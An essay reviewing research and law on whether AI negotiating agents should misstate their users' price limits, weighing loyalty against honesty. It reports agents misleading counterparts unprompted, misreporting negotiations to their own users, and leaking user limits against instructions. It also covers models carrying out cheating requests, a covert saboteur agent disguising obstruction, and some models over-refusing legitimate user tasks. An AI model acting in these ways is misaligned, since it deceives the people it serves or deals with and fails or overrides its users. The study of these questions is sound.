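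The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Users hardly noticed the difference. They rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

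These results don't show that honest agents do as well for their principals as dishonest ones. Anthropic didn't measure whether the agents told the truth, and an agent can be truthful or not whether it is aggressive or friendly. Employees also chose their own instructions, and so few took part that the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Another experiment suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions*, by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. The results depended at least as much on who wrote the instructions as on the information or code the agents shared. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), attributes part of this to "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own aims. Anthropic acknowledges that the two findings are in some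 tension. If Imas and colleagues are right, a user may lose out merely by describing a true preference badly.

### What an unsure agent can truthfully say

Suppose Rowan's agent thinks the bike could be worth anything from $60 to $130 to him. Saying "It's worth $95 to Rowan" would present a guess as a fact. The agent could truthfully give the range, but this would encourage Celine's agent to push for a price near $130. It can instead decline to discuss value. If a form has room for only one number, the agent can enter its average estimate and, if the form allows, label it as an estimate.

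The agent can also state where a claim comes from. "Rowan told me he could spend $100" and "I expect he'd like this, because he asked for any kind of bike" give the other side different reasons to believe the agent. Naming the source doesn't excuse a claim that the agent has reason to think is false. If Rowan has admitted that $70 isn't really his limit, "Rowan told me his limit is $70" is literally true but misleading.

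Otherwise, the agent can ask. Suppose the bike is equally likely to be worth $60 or $130 to Rowan, and Celine offers it at $80, take it or leave it. Buying without asking has an expected gain of $15. If the agent asks first and buys only if the answer is $130, the expected gain is $25, so asking is worth $10. At a price of $55, the agent should buy regardless of the answer, so asking is worth nothing.

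Each question also takes the user's time. In one test in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026), an agent that ignored this asked 1.79 times as many questions, and the overall benefit to users fell once their time was counted. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) describes language models that question bidders in ordinary language and infer what they would pay for different bundles of goods. In tests, this greatly reduced the communication needed while keeping the allocations good, but the bidders were themselves language models. Dube adds that the design assumes bidders are honest with their proxies.

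Pan and colleagues found that users who took part throughout got 13.7 per cent more on average, while those who only had a conversation at the start got 7.0 per cent more. The comparison agents already had exact preferences, so the gain can't have come from better information. It was largest in games about dividing money, where holding firm helps, and absent in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods. An agent that doesn't know what its user wants might gain more by asking.

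The user can give a useful answer only if the agent describes the negotiation accurately. In about 13 per cent of the runs with a user, the agent told its user something inaccurate about the negotiation or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. One agent pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so.

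## The argument from loyalty to the user

Rowan's agent works for Rowan, not for Celine. If telling her agent that $70 is the limit would get him the bike for less, a loyal agent apparently ought to say so. The full argument has four premises:

- An agent should advance its user's interests within the law.
- Overstating or understating how much the user cares sometimes advances those interests.
- The user has authorised the misstatement, or would do so if asked.
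- No duty to the counterpart outweighs these reasons.

Whether a duty to the counterpart outweighs them is a separate question, about honesty. The other premises concern only the user, and someone who cared only about Rowan could still dispute them.

### What loyalty means for a human agent

In American law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Courts and legislatures take much of their guidance on agency law from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the rules.

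Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate the duty of loyalty with an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the full $10,000 and keep the difference, because any benefit from the task belongs to the principal. Agents must also stay within their authority, which covers whatever they "reasonably understand" the task to require. An agent told to send a document overnight may choose the courier, but one who spends $150 when told to spend at most $100 may have to cover the extra $50. The Restatement also requires agents to act with care, keep the principal's secrets and share information the principal needs.

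The same body of law protects the people an agent deals with. If an agent claims authority it doesn't have, the other party can sue it for the resulting loss. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on how badly these rules fit AI, adds that human agents are personally liable for fraud and misrepresentation even when acting within their authority, and that the principal may be liable too. In the paper's example, a homeowner tells an estate agent to describe a house with a crack in it as "well-maintained". The estate agent has good reason to refuse, since the buyers could sue and the state could revoke the agent's licence.

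Loyalty therefore doesn't excuse fraud, but it might still support lawful misstatements, such as most bluffs about price limits. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the user "except when the actions violate the law". They imagine an agent that has to buy a phonograph for under $500. It passes over the cheapest seller for one that has promised to help end animal cruelty, because that cause fits the values its developer trained into it. They think this falls short of loyalty. By the same reasoning, an agent that refused to bluff because its developer had trained it to be honest would be spending Rowan's money on the developer's principles.

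But loyalty is mainly a rule about whose interests an agent serves. It forbids the agent to favour itself or its developer over Rowan, but it doesn't require the agent to use every lawful means of saving him money. Riedl and Desai don't discuss bluffing. They treat honesty as a separate requirement, and want to extend it so that agents also disclose whom they represent. The comparison with the phonograph does show that a developer shouldn't hide a policy against making false statements. If Rowan knows about the policy before he starts, he can use a different agent or do his own haggling.

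### Whether these duties bind software

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that existing law gives an AI agent no duty of loyalty because it treats software as an instrument of the person using it. They argue that courts are also unlikely to impose the duty on the companies that build and run agents, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They call agency law "a template for what the duty should look like" and ask Congress to impose that duty on companies, starting with areas such as health care and finance.

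The brief's proposed obligations also fit the narrower reading of loyalty. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that might influence the agent, avoid steering users towards their own products, use collected data only for the user's task, and get consent before certain high-stakes actions. All four protect users from the company, and none requires an agent to mislead a counterpart.

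Agency law is therefore only an analogy here, though part of it applies well to software, since a principal who can't watch every step needs to know that the agent isn't working for someone else. But an estate agent who lies may lose money and a career. A model has neither, so any limit on its lying has to come from its design or from the company that runs it.

It is also unclear who would answer for a model's misrepresentation. If software is the user's instrument, Celine would presumably complain to Rowan first. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the company providing the agent should take full responsibility, but notes that companies often limit their liability in their terms of service, and that it may be hard to show whether the model's trainer, its host or another developer caused the problem. Rowan could have to answer for a lie he neither wrote nor saw, so his agent should at least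 tell him what it has told Celine's agent.

### One deal and the next

Suppose Celine's agent offers the bike at $80. The bike is worth $95 to Rowan, so he would gain $15 by accepting. His agent could instead claim that he would pay at most $70, and refuse to go higher. If Celine's agent gives in, Rowan gains $25, and if it ends the talks, he gains nothing. Making the claim is therefore better than accepting only if the chance that Celine's agent gives in is above 60 per cent.

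The agent could also make the claim while planning to accept $80 if it fails. That is safer in this deal, as long as the offer stays open, but accepting $80 shows that the claim was false. If Rowan later wants Celine's helmet and really can't pay more than $20, his agent may have no way to convince hers.

Whether the lie saves money in the long run depends partly on how many more deals there will be. Suppose it saves Rowan $10, but there is a one in five chance that his colleagues find out and the loss of trust costs him $5 in every later deal. The expected cost is $1 per later deal, so he comes out ahead only if he expects fewer than ten of them. Someone who buys one bike from a stranger risks little, because the two are unlikely to deal with each other again.

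But counterparts may learn to distrust the product instead of the person. If thousands of people use the same model, each user's lie makes the others' true limits slightly less believable. Each user might still gain by lying, even though all of them would do better with an agent that sellers knew to be truthful. A company that has to choose one policy for all its users can't settle the matter by appealing to loyalty to Rowan alone.

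Liability depends more on what the lie is about. Understating a limit seldom has legal consequences, but inventing a rival offer could count as fraud, and Rowan would bear some of that risk without having chosen it.

The gain may also not come from misstating preferences, since most haggling experiments can't separate the effect of lying from that of hard offers. The clearest evidence that lying helps is the fruit-basket study by Gratch and colleagues, in which a lie about priorities made an unequal offer easier to accept. That is enough to show that misstatement sometimes helps the user, which is all the premise requires. But an agent that lied whenever it could would often take these risks without any gain.

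### Silence, general instructions and orders

Rowan might say nothing about bluffing, ask his agent to drive a hard bargain, or tell it to say that he can't go above $70.

The case for bluffing without any instruction is that the user has implicitly authorized it. Where everybody understates their limit, an agent asked to buy a bike could reasonably think it may do the same, just as an agent asked to send a document may choose the courier. But many people would object to a lie told in their name, whereas the choice of courier is unlikely to embarrass them. Wrongly assuming permission to lie is also hard to undo. If the agent wrongly assumes it doesn't have permission, the mistake usually costs the user a few dollars, and the agent could have avoided it by asking one question in the interview.

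Language models sometimes mislead others without being given permission to lie. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told each of their grocery agents that its limit "will not be exposed to the other agent". That sentence promises confidentiality without permitting lies, but the typical informed agent still misled its counterpart. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents playing a game announced what they would do next, and 44 per cent of their announcements were false when they had no permission to lie, compared with 65 per cent when they had explicit permission. The study compared each announcement with the agent's next action, so some of the false announcements may have been changes of mind. The increase still suggests that permission affects how agents behave.

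A general instruction such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first", which one employee gave in Project Deal, clearly authorises low offers. It doesn't mention false statements, and an agent can follow it completely without making any.

An explicit order from Rowan does authorise the lie as far as his own interests are concerned. He has accepted the risk to his money and reputation, and he can't complain that the agent acted without his consent. But he can't consent on Celine's behalf, and although the order makes him responsible for the lie, the agent's claim is still false.

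### What people say they would authorise

In the first study of *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020), 741 Americans imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a home. Some imagined doing it themselves and others imagined programming an agent to do it. They rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this").

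People who imagined using an agent endorsed deception slightly more, averaging 4.17 against 3.86. The difference came mainly from less experienced negotiators, since experienced ones endorsed deception about equally either way. A second study of 173 people found a similar gap, 4.00 against 3.74, but it was not statistically significant.

These averages combine misrepresentation with displays of anger or disappointment and with withholding information, such as one's real bottom line, so the separate scores matter more here. In the first study, withholding averaged 5.09 and misrepresentation 3.69, which is below the middle of the scale. The misrepresentation items included misstating the user's goals and interests and exaggerating the user's alternatives. An agent could fairly assume that its user wants the bottom line kept private, but it would often be wrong if it assumed that the user would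 approve of such misstatements.

These opinions also aren't very stable. In a third study, 190 people chose their agent's tactics, spent ten minutes negotiating against an automated agent, and then chose again. Endorsement of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who had faced a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who had faced a tough one. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was significant. None of the opponents had lied or withheld anything. If ten minutes with a tough opponent can change what people would authorise, an agent should be wary of relying on an answer its user gave last month, or while angry at a seller.

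### Letting the agent work out the lie

People's behaviour suggests they are more willing to benefit from dishonesty than to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people report ten die rolls, each paying one to six cents depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed it in one of three ways.

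| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a program, with a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By a program, trained on a set of examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| By a program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates among those who did were nearly the same. People with the dial could get false reports without specifying them, while people writing rules had to tell the program, for example, to report a 3 as a 6.

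Turning the dial towards profit does, to some extent, authorise lying. The dial openly set accuracy against profit, so anyone who turned it that way presumably expected false reports and can't disclaim responsibility for all of them. But turning the dial doesn't show that they would have approved any particular false report, and the results for the rules suggest that many people wouldn't have. "Get me the best price" is even weaker authorisation, because it doesn't mention accuracy and an honest agent can try to do it.

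Rowan's agent could apply a stricter test by showing him the sentence "Rowan can't go above $70" before sending it, so that it acts on his decision rather than on a guess about what he would tolerate. Quite a few users might approve the sentence, since many people consider it normal to bluff about a price, whereas a die has only one correct reading.

Delegating to people has similar effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people choosing someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever gave away the least. But in its own results, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Mell and colleagues also discuss work by Celso de Melo and others, who found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent to negotiate. Those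 people had to specify a response to every possible offer, so perhaps having to spell out what the agent will do matters more than whether there is an agent.

When a principal does ask for a lie, a human agent may refuse. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, then gave them to 975 human agents and to language models. In a related experiment, participants reported their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. In the two tasks, human agents fully carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing lost them money. The models carried out about 60 per cent of these requests in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

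The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All are well behind today's models, so current rates may be quite different. In the dice task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop the three newer models from misreporting rolls. A specific ban on misreporting the dice, added to the end of the user's message, worked much better. A developer who doesn't want agents to misstate limits should probably prohibit it explicitly.

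### Agents that give the limit away

An agent can also fail its user by revealing too much. The study behind Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) found that some agents revealed their user's spending limit. The article also describes an agent that broke the limit, paying $900 for an iPhone with a list price of about $1,000 when its user had hoped to spend $500.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy electronics, cars and houses from one another. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 per cent below the wholesale price to 20 per cent above the retail price. The buyers' instructions included "Don't reveal your budget unless necessary", but when sellers asked early on, many buyers told them. Sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers with large budgets paid more than the list price. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and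 the two DeepSeek models never did, while the other four did at least occasionally.

A large budget may hurt the user even if the agent keeps it private. Discounts generally shrank as the buyer's budget grew, and they were nearly 9 percentage points smaller with some budgets than with others. Part of this is automatic, since a buyer who can't afford the list price can only close a deal at a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with ample budgets accept a price as soon as it was affordable, although they were told to get the lowest price possible. An agent should treat the budget only as an upper limit and keep bargaining below it.

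Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much disclosure can harm a user. Liu turned five duties from agency law into automatic checks and tested agents in negotiations over refunds, medical bills, private sales and similar matters. One simple program kept its user's secrets, shared useful evidence, appealed when told an offer was final, and asked before accepting terms that needed approval. None of this requires a false statement. The program obtained 70 per cent of the gain that a faithful agent could have achieved. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, that figure fell to zero.

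The drop is so complete because Liu's counterpart follows a fixed rule. As soon as it receives the limit, it offers exactly that and makes no further concessions. Liu acknowledges that this rule is harsher than the behavior of today's models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have been given. The result is best read as a measure of how much disclosure hurts the user when the counterpart exploits it fully.

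Liu also tested 17 models with publicly available weights, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They revealed the user's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. Of the agreements they reached, 48 per cent broke at least one duty.

Agents can also reveal how much a user cares without giving a number. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), a woman selling her car tells her agent not to reveal her $12,000 minimum or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent says $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". Everything the agent says about her may be true, but it has disobeyed her twice and agreed to less than her minimum.

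Hints like this may be more common than outright disclosure. *MAGPIE* (2025) tested agents in negotiations without telling them which facts were sensitive. GPT-4 fully revealed 11.0 per cent of the private information and partly revealed or hinted at another 48.8 per cent.

### A right to silence

Loyalty to the user supports withholding the user's limit more strongly than it supports lying about it. The limit is private information, which agency law requires human agents to protect, and most people seem to want their agent to withhold it. If the agent stays silent, the user has no false statement to answer for, and the agent's credibility doesn't suffer if the truth comes out later. Celine's agent has no claim to know Rowan's limit, and it can still make an offer and see whether Rowan's agent accepts.

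A rule against lying therefore doesn't have to require an agent to answer. Rowan's agent also doesn't need special permission to keep quiet, because buying at a good price plainly includes not telling the seller the most the buyer would pay.

But an agent that never states its user's limit may still reveal it through its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes Alice, whose agent is buying health insurance with a private budget of $3,000. The agent's offers rise in large steps and then level off just below $3,000, so the insurer can work out the budget. The paper proposes adding random variation to the offers, which in tests reduced the accuracy of such guesses by 43 to 50 per cent without making the deals worse for the user. An honest agent could use this method because it hides the limit without asserting a false one.

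The right to silence also has limits. *Trilemma* (2026) defines deception as systematically trying to make someone believe something false, which an agent can do by omission as well as by lying. Declining to state Rowan's price limit leaves Celine's agent uncertain but doesn't deceive it. Suppose, however, that Rowan's agent truthfully said he was about to buy another bike, and that sale then fell through. If the agent stayed silent and let Celine's agent lower the price to compete with that sale, it would be using silence to maintain a false belief. Loyalty to Rowan's privacy doesn't justify this, because the agent would be protecting its own outdated claim rather than a secret about how much he wants the bike.

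An agent can also be too secretive for its user's good. Li and Shi tested 13 models, and three refused so broadly that they often failed to carry out legitimate requests from their own user, such as summarising the user's notes. On the main set of tasks, these three leaked private facts in only 3 per cent of runs but neglected something they should have done in 67 per cent. Nine others leaked in 12 per cent and neglected something in 14 per cent. Neither special instructions nor further training got rid of both problems at once.

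Rowan is entitled to decide whether his agent reveals his limit. In a second-price auction, he would lose the bike if the agent refused to enter his $95 limit as a bid. He may also want Celine to know that he needs the bike for work, so that she might hold it for him until Monday. An agent that treats every fact about its user as a secret would fail him in both cases.

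## The argument from honesty to the other side

Celine may get less for her bike because of what Rowan's agent tells her side, though she didn't choose that agent and can't give it instructions. The case for being honest with her has four premises. First, counterparts rely, at least a little, on what agents assert. Second, a model that misstates Rowan's limits will do the same for its other users, so its designers are choosing a policy. Third, if exaggeration becomes widespread, statements about how much something matters stop being informative, which hurts people who have something true to say. Fourth, agents can protect their users without making false statements, by staying silent and making firm offers.

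Reliance is the easiest of these to establish, because a bluff works only if the other side gives it some weight. In the fruit-basket study by Gratch and colleagues, people accepted an unequal offer far more often after the agent lied about its priorities. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight, and others in which they gave information too little. Reliance alone doesn't make a bluff wrong, because an experienced haggler may have knowingly accepted the risk of being bluffed, but an agent seldom knows whether it is dealing with such a person.

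### One bluff or a policy

Suppose stating a false limit moves the price by $5 in the user's favour nine times in ten. The tenth time, it ruins a deal that would have brought each side $10. The counterpart loses $5.50 on average, but the user gains $3.50, so a user who thinks only about this deal should want the bluff.

For a company that represents both sides, the $5 is no gain, because it only passes from one customer to another. The ruined deals cost its customers a combined $2 per bluff. The loss can be much larger when agents misstate priorities, as it was when the two colleagues both lied about the parking space and the office and each got the one they wanted less.

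That gives the company a selfish reason to rule out false limits, but only if its agents often represent both sides of a negotiation. If its customers mostly deal with outsiders, the customers keep the $3.50 gain and the outsiders bear the $5.50 loss. A developer that cares only about its customers could therefore accept these figures and still train its agents to bluff, so the policy argument supports honesty in general only for someone who also counts the outsiders' losses.

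### How exaggeration empties words

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything, and nobody can check it. Most statements about how much a user cares are cheap talk. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can carry when the two sides want somewhat different things. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model.

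In a simple example, an office manager decides how many hours a month Rowan gets in a quiet room. Rowan's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours, and only his agent knows the figure. The manager wants to give him exactly what he needs, while Rowan wants 10 hours more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the hours Rowan gets and the hours that side wants him to get.

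If the manager believes whatever the agent says, an agent whose user needs 40 hours will claim 50. Once the manager learns to subtract 10, the agent will claim 60. The manager therefore can't work out the exact need from the agent's figure, because whatever the manager subtracts, the agent has a reason to add more.

The agent can still have reason to be truthful if its message is vaguer. Suppose it says only "low" if Rowan needs less than 30 hours and "high" if he needs more. The manager gives him the average for that group, 15 hours for "low" and 65 for "high". If Rowan needs exactly 30 hours, he would like 40, and both 15 and 65 are 25 hours away. He is better off with 15 hours if he needs less than 30 and with 65 if he needs more, so the agent can't help him by misreporting his need.

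The same reasoning applies for any extra amount *b* that the user wants. The amount wanted by a person on the boundary between two groups must lie halfway between the two groups' averages, so each group's range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a *b* of 10, the ranges are 30 and 70 hours long. A third group won't fit, since even ranges of 0, 40 and 80 hours would add up to more than 100. If Rowan wanted only one extra hour, the agent could use seven groups. If he wanted 25 or more, the manager would learn nothing from the agent's message.

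The table gives each side's typical miss, meaning the square root of its average loss.

| What the manager learns | Manager's typical miss | Rowan's typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's exact need | 0 hours | 10 hours |
| Whether it is low or high | 17.6 hours | 20.2 hours |
| Nothing | 28.9 hours | 30.6 hours |

The temptation to exaggerate therefore hurts Rowan as well as the manager. Rowan would do best if his agent exaggerated and the manager believed it, but the manager won't. Of the results in the table, he should prefer the first, which requires an agent that doesn't exaggerate and a manager who knows that. The agent can't achieve this just by promising to be honest, because the promise is cheap talk too.

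This result depends on the manager wanting to help. Celine doesn't want to charge Rowan less for the bike because he values it less. If saying "$70 is the limit" reliably lowered the price, every buyer would say it, whatever their limit, so she can't tell from the words alone which buyers mean it. When everyone exaggerates, listeners therefore lose less information about price limits than about urgency, need and priorities, where they would often like to respond to a true answer.

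### Language models that add a margin

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the agent's part in this game. Each model knew the true figure, its margin (the amount by which its own wishes differed from the listener's), and how the game would score the result. The models mostly stated the true figure plus their margin, although in theory they should have become vague. In the quiet-room example, this means claiming 50 hours for a need of 40. With the smallest margin, 99.5 per cent of their numbers were almost exactly this sum, even though a third of the prompts stressed accurate and honest communication. When the models had nothing to gain, they stated the true figure every time.

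Some of the models could be strategically vague. When the researchers told them how many groups the theory called for, the four reasoning models named a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, while the other four almost never did.

A listener who knows about the margin can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains nothing. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested only this kind of listener, a statistical program that had learned from each model's messages. An unsuspecting manager would have given the models exactly the hours they asked for. Whether the models lied is also debatable, because they usually sent a bare number, and "50" could be a request for 50 hours rather than a claim to need them.

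An exaggeration can do harm even when everybody recognizes it. A manager who has learned to subtract 10 from every figure will give only 30 hours to someone who truthfully asks for 40. Even if only a few agents inflate their figures at first, honest agents eventually come under pressure to do the same.

### What a track record can restore

An agent's reports can become credible again when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) notes that agents who talk over a long period can revise their beliefs about one another's reliability. Suppose the manager believes Rowan's exact figures until he catches the agent exaggerating, and afterwards believes only reports of "low" or "high". Exaggerating by 10 hours cuts Rowan's loss for the month from 100 to 0. But if the manager catches the agent, Rowan's average loss in every later month rises from 100 to about 408.

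If the manager always finds out, honesty is better for Rowan as long as the chance of the arrangement lasting another month is above about 24 per cent. If the manager finds out only one time in ten, that chance has to be above about 76 per cent. Concern for reputation can therefore keep an agent honest in a long relationship even when its lies are hard to detect, but it gives someone selling one bike to a stranger little reason to be honest.

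This depends on how the manager would find out about a bluff. Celine can ask to see a rival offer, but nobody can inspect how much Rowan wants a bike. If his agent accepts a price above its stated limit, that is some evidence that the limit was a bluff. A marketplace could publish how often each agent goes beyond its stated limits. An agent could avoid adding to that count by walking away whenever a bluff failed, but its user would then lose those deals, just as if the limit had been real.

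Developers can check more of what an agent says than a counterpart can. An agent's instructions often contain the user's real limit, so an auditor could compare those instructions with what the agent told the other side, across thousands of negotiations. This would require access to private conversations, and it wouldn't catch a user who had lied to the agent. But it would show whether a model makes false claims about what it has been told, and nobody can run that test on a human negotiator.

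A track record helps only if agents act on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each deal covered five issues and needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly tried to make every negotiation fail and disguised its obstruction as principled bargaining. After each project, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness, and only these ratings carried over to the next project.

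In the main setting, agents ranked the saboteur below everyone else in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments by the fifth project. But the ratings didn't significantly increase the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Grok 4.1 Fast did better when its prompt also explained how to use trust in proposals and votes. In the setting where this helped most, its agreement rate was 68.5 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent for agents without ratings. With the same instructions but identical ratings for everybody, the rate was only 49 per cent, so the improvement depended on ratings that distinguished between agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur at least as well but gained less.

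These results probably overstate how well reputation would work against exaggeration. A saboteur can be identified by the deals it rejects, but there may be no evidence that an agent has slightly overstated how much its user cares. Sarker and colleagues also use "honest" to mean willing to reach a deal, and didn't check whether the agents they called honest told the truth.

One of their results is a warning for anyone designing a reputation system. When Gemini scored its counterparts on a fixed list of behaviours, only 27 to 30 per cent of the votes it cast on distrusted agents' proposals were on proposals from the saboteur. Most of the rest were on proposals from hard bargainers who really did want a deal. Firm offers are supposed to be the honest agent's alternative to lying, and a system that mistakes firmness for bad faith would penalise agents for making them.

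### A stricter standard for machines

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for holding AI to more precise standards of truthfulness than people. Social norms and laws against fraud, perjury and defamation govern human lies. For AI, the paper defines "lies" as falsehoods that are "actively selected for", so no one has to show what a machine intended. By this definition, an agent lies if it misstates its principal's limits because it was trained with rewards for good prices, even if its developer never wanted it to.

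There are good reasons to hold people and AI agents to different standards of honesty in bargaining. A person who bluffs about a price affects one deal, while one training decision can affect millions. It is also usually impossible to prove what a person would really have paid, but an agent's instructions may record that figure, so a standard that would be unworkable for people could be practical for their agents.

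Some readers doubted that anyone should have the power to judge what AI may say. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Truthful AI*, one commenter feared that competing evaluators would divide the internet into camps, each with its own approved beliefs, and suggested instead banning or regulating AI systems built to persuade people. A separate comment proposed letting people opt into a truthfulness standard and choose among competing evaluators. In the question-and-answer session *AMA on Truthful AI*, someone asked whether politicians and executives inspired by the paper might put more pressure on AI systems to believe or state falsehoods.

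These worries are serious for politics and religion, where an evaluator would have to decide contested questions, but they matter much less for a price limit. An evaluator needs only the instructions and the conversation to tell whether Rowan's agent lied. The opt-in suggestion also suits bargaining well, because two users who both choose certified agents could each rely on what the other's agent says. Regulating all persuasive systems would be clumsier, since it would also cover an agent that gets good prices without making false statements.

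### OpenAI's rule on lying

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. By default, a model shouldn't mislead its user, the developer or third parties, which would include a counterpart such as Celine. The user or developer can override this default with an explicit instruction, but not through hints or context. A separate rule, which no user can remove, prohibits deception by agents unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it.

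OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why an explicit order is required. Truthfulness is meant to make models predictable, and requiring users to ask for anything else keeps the change visible. Three orders that Rowan might give illustrate how this requirement applies.

"Get a good price" doesn't authorise a false statement, even in a market where bluffing is common. A defender of bluffing might reply that OpenAI lets a model invent statistics for a satirical article because it isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Perhaps nobody reasonably expects the truth about price limits either. The cases still differ, because the satirist asked for made-up figures and Celine didn't.

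The instruction "Do not reveal my limit" allows the agent to decline to answer and keep making offers, but not to state a false limit. The honesty rule also covers lies of omission, which it defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Keeping the limit from the seller at the user's request doesn't meet that definition, because it withholds nothing from the user.

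A persistent seller could ask, "Would he pay $60? What about $70?" and treat the first refusal to answer as a clue to his limit. OpenAI discusses a similar problem with confidential instructions. From best to worst, it ranks refusing to answer, lying by omission, lying outright, and revealing the secret. But the passage covers information protected by higher-level rules, and OpenAI expects it to matter very rarely, so applying it to a bike buyer's limit would be a stretch. Rowan's agent can avoid the problem by refusing all such questions from the start.

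"Say I cannot pay more than $50" is an explicit order that overrides the default rule on lying, so the agent may say this even if it knows that Rowan would pay $95. That rule then no longer protects Celine, though some limits remain. Users can't override OpenAI's prohibitions on breaking the law, and OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead others may violate its usage policies.

OpenAI's rule thus deals mainly with authorisation. It stops an agent from deciding for itself that Rowan would want it to lie, which is valuable because many users wouldn't. But it doesn't entitle the counterpart to the truth, and a lie misleads Celine just as much whether Rowan ordered it or his agent made it up. Anyone persuaded by the argument from honesty would want a stricter rule.

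OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the Model Spec, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. Neither summary mentions a change to the rule on lying, though both refer to small edits without listing them. The rule applies only to OpenAI's models, and other developers may have different rules.

Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newest model tested, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 87 per cent. The tests were short text conversations about everyday tasks and didn't include agents acting in the world, so they can't show how often the models lie in negotiations.

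In the grocery experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often misled their counterparts without being instructed to, if the judge's ratings are roughly right. The rule prohibits this by default.

### If the other side keeps lying

An honest agent may lose out to dishonest ones. Celine's agent could invent a rival offer of $85 to push Rowan's honest agent up from $65, but Rowan's agent couldn't invent a cheaper bike in return. If Celine's agent knew that Rowan's agent always answered truthfully, it could find Rowan's limit with a few yes-or-no questions. In the quiet-room example, the honest user loses hours because reported preferences are discounted to account for other people's exaggerations.

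An agent should respond to the first two problems with caution rather than lies. An honest agent doesn't have to believe what it hears. It can ask for proof of the $85 offer, ignore the claim or walk away, and it can refuse to answer the yes-or-no questions. It can also open with a low offer. In the sealed-offer game, both sides shade only through their offers, so a ban on false statements wouldn't have made either of them worse off.

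The discount is harder to escape, because the manager applies it to anyone he can't recognise as honest. Certification would help, and so would separating the claim from the request. Rowan's agent can truthfully say, "He needs 40 hours and would like 50." A suspicious manager might still take 10 off the first figure, but the agent has given him a reason not to, and over several months he could compare that figure with how much Rowan uses the room.

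An honest agent still has to give up the kind of advantage that the lie gained in the fruit-basket study. According to the argument from honesty, this loss is acceptable because the gain would have come from someone else's false belief.

### If people may bluff

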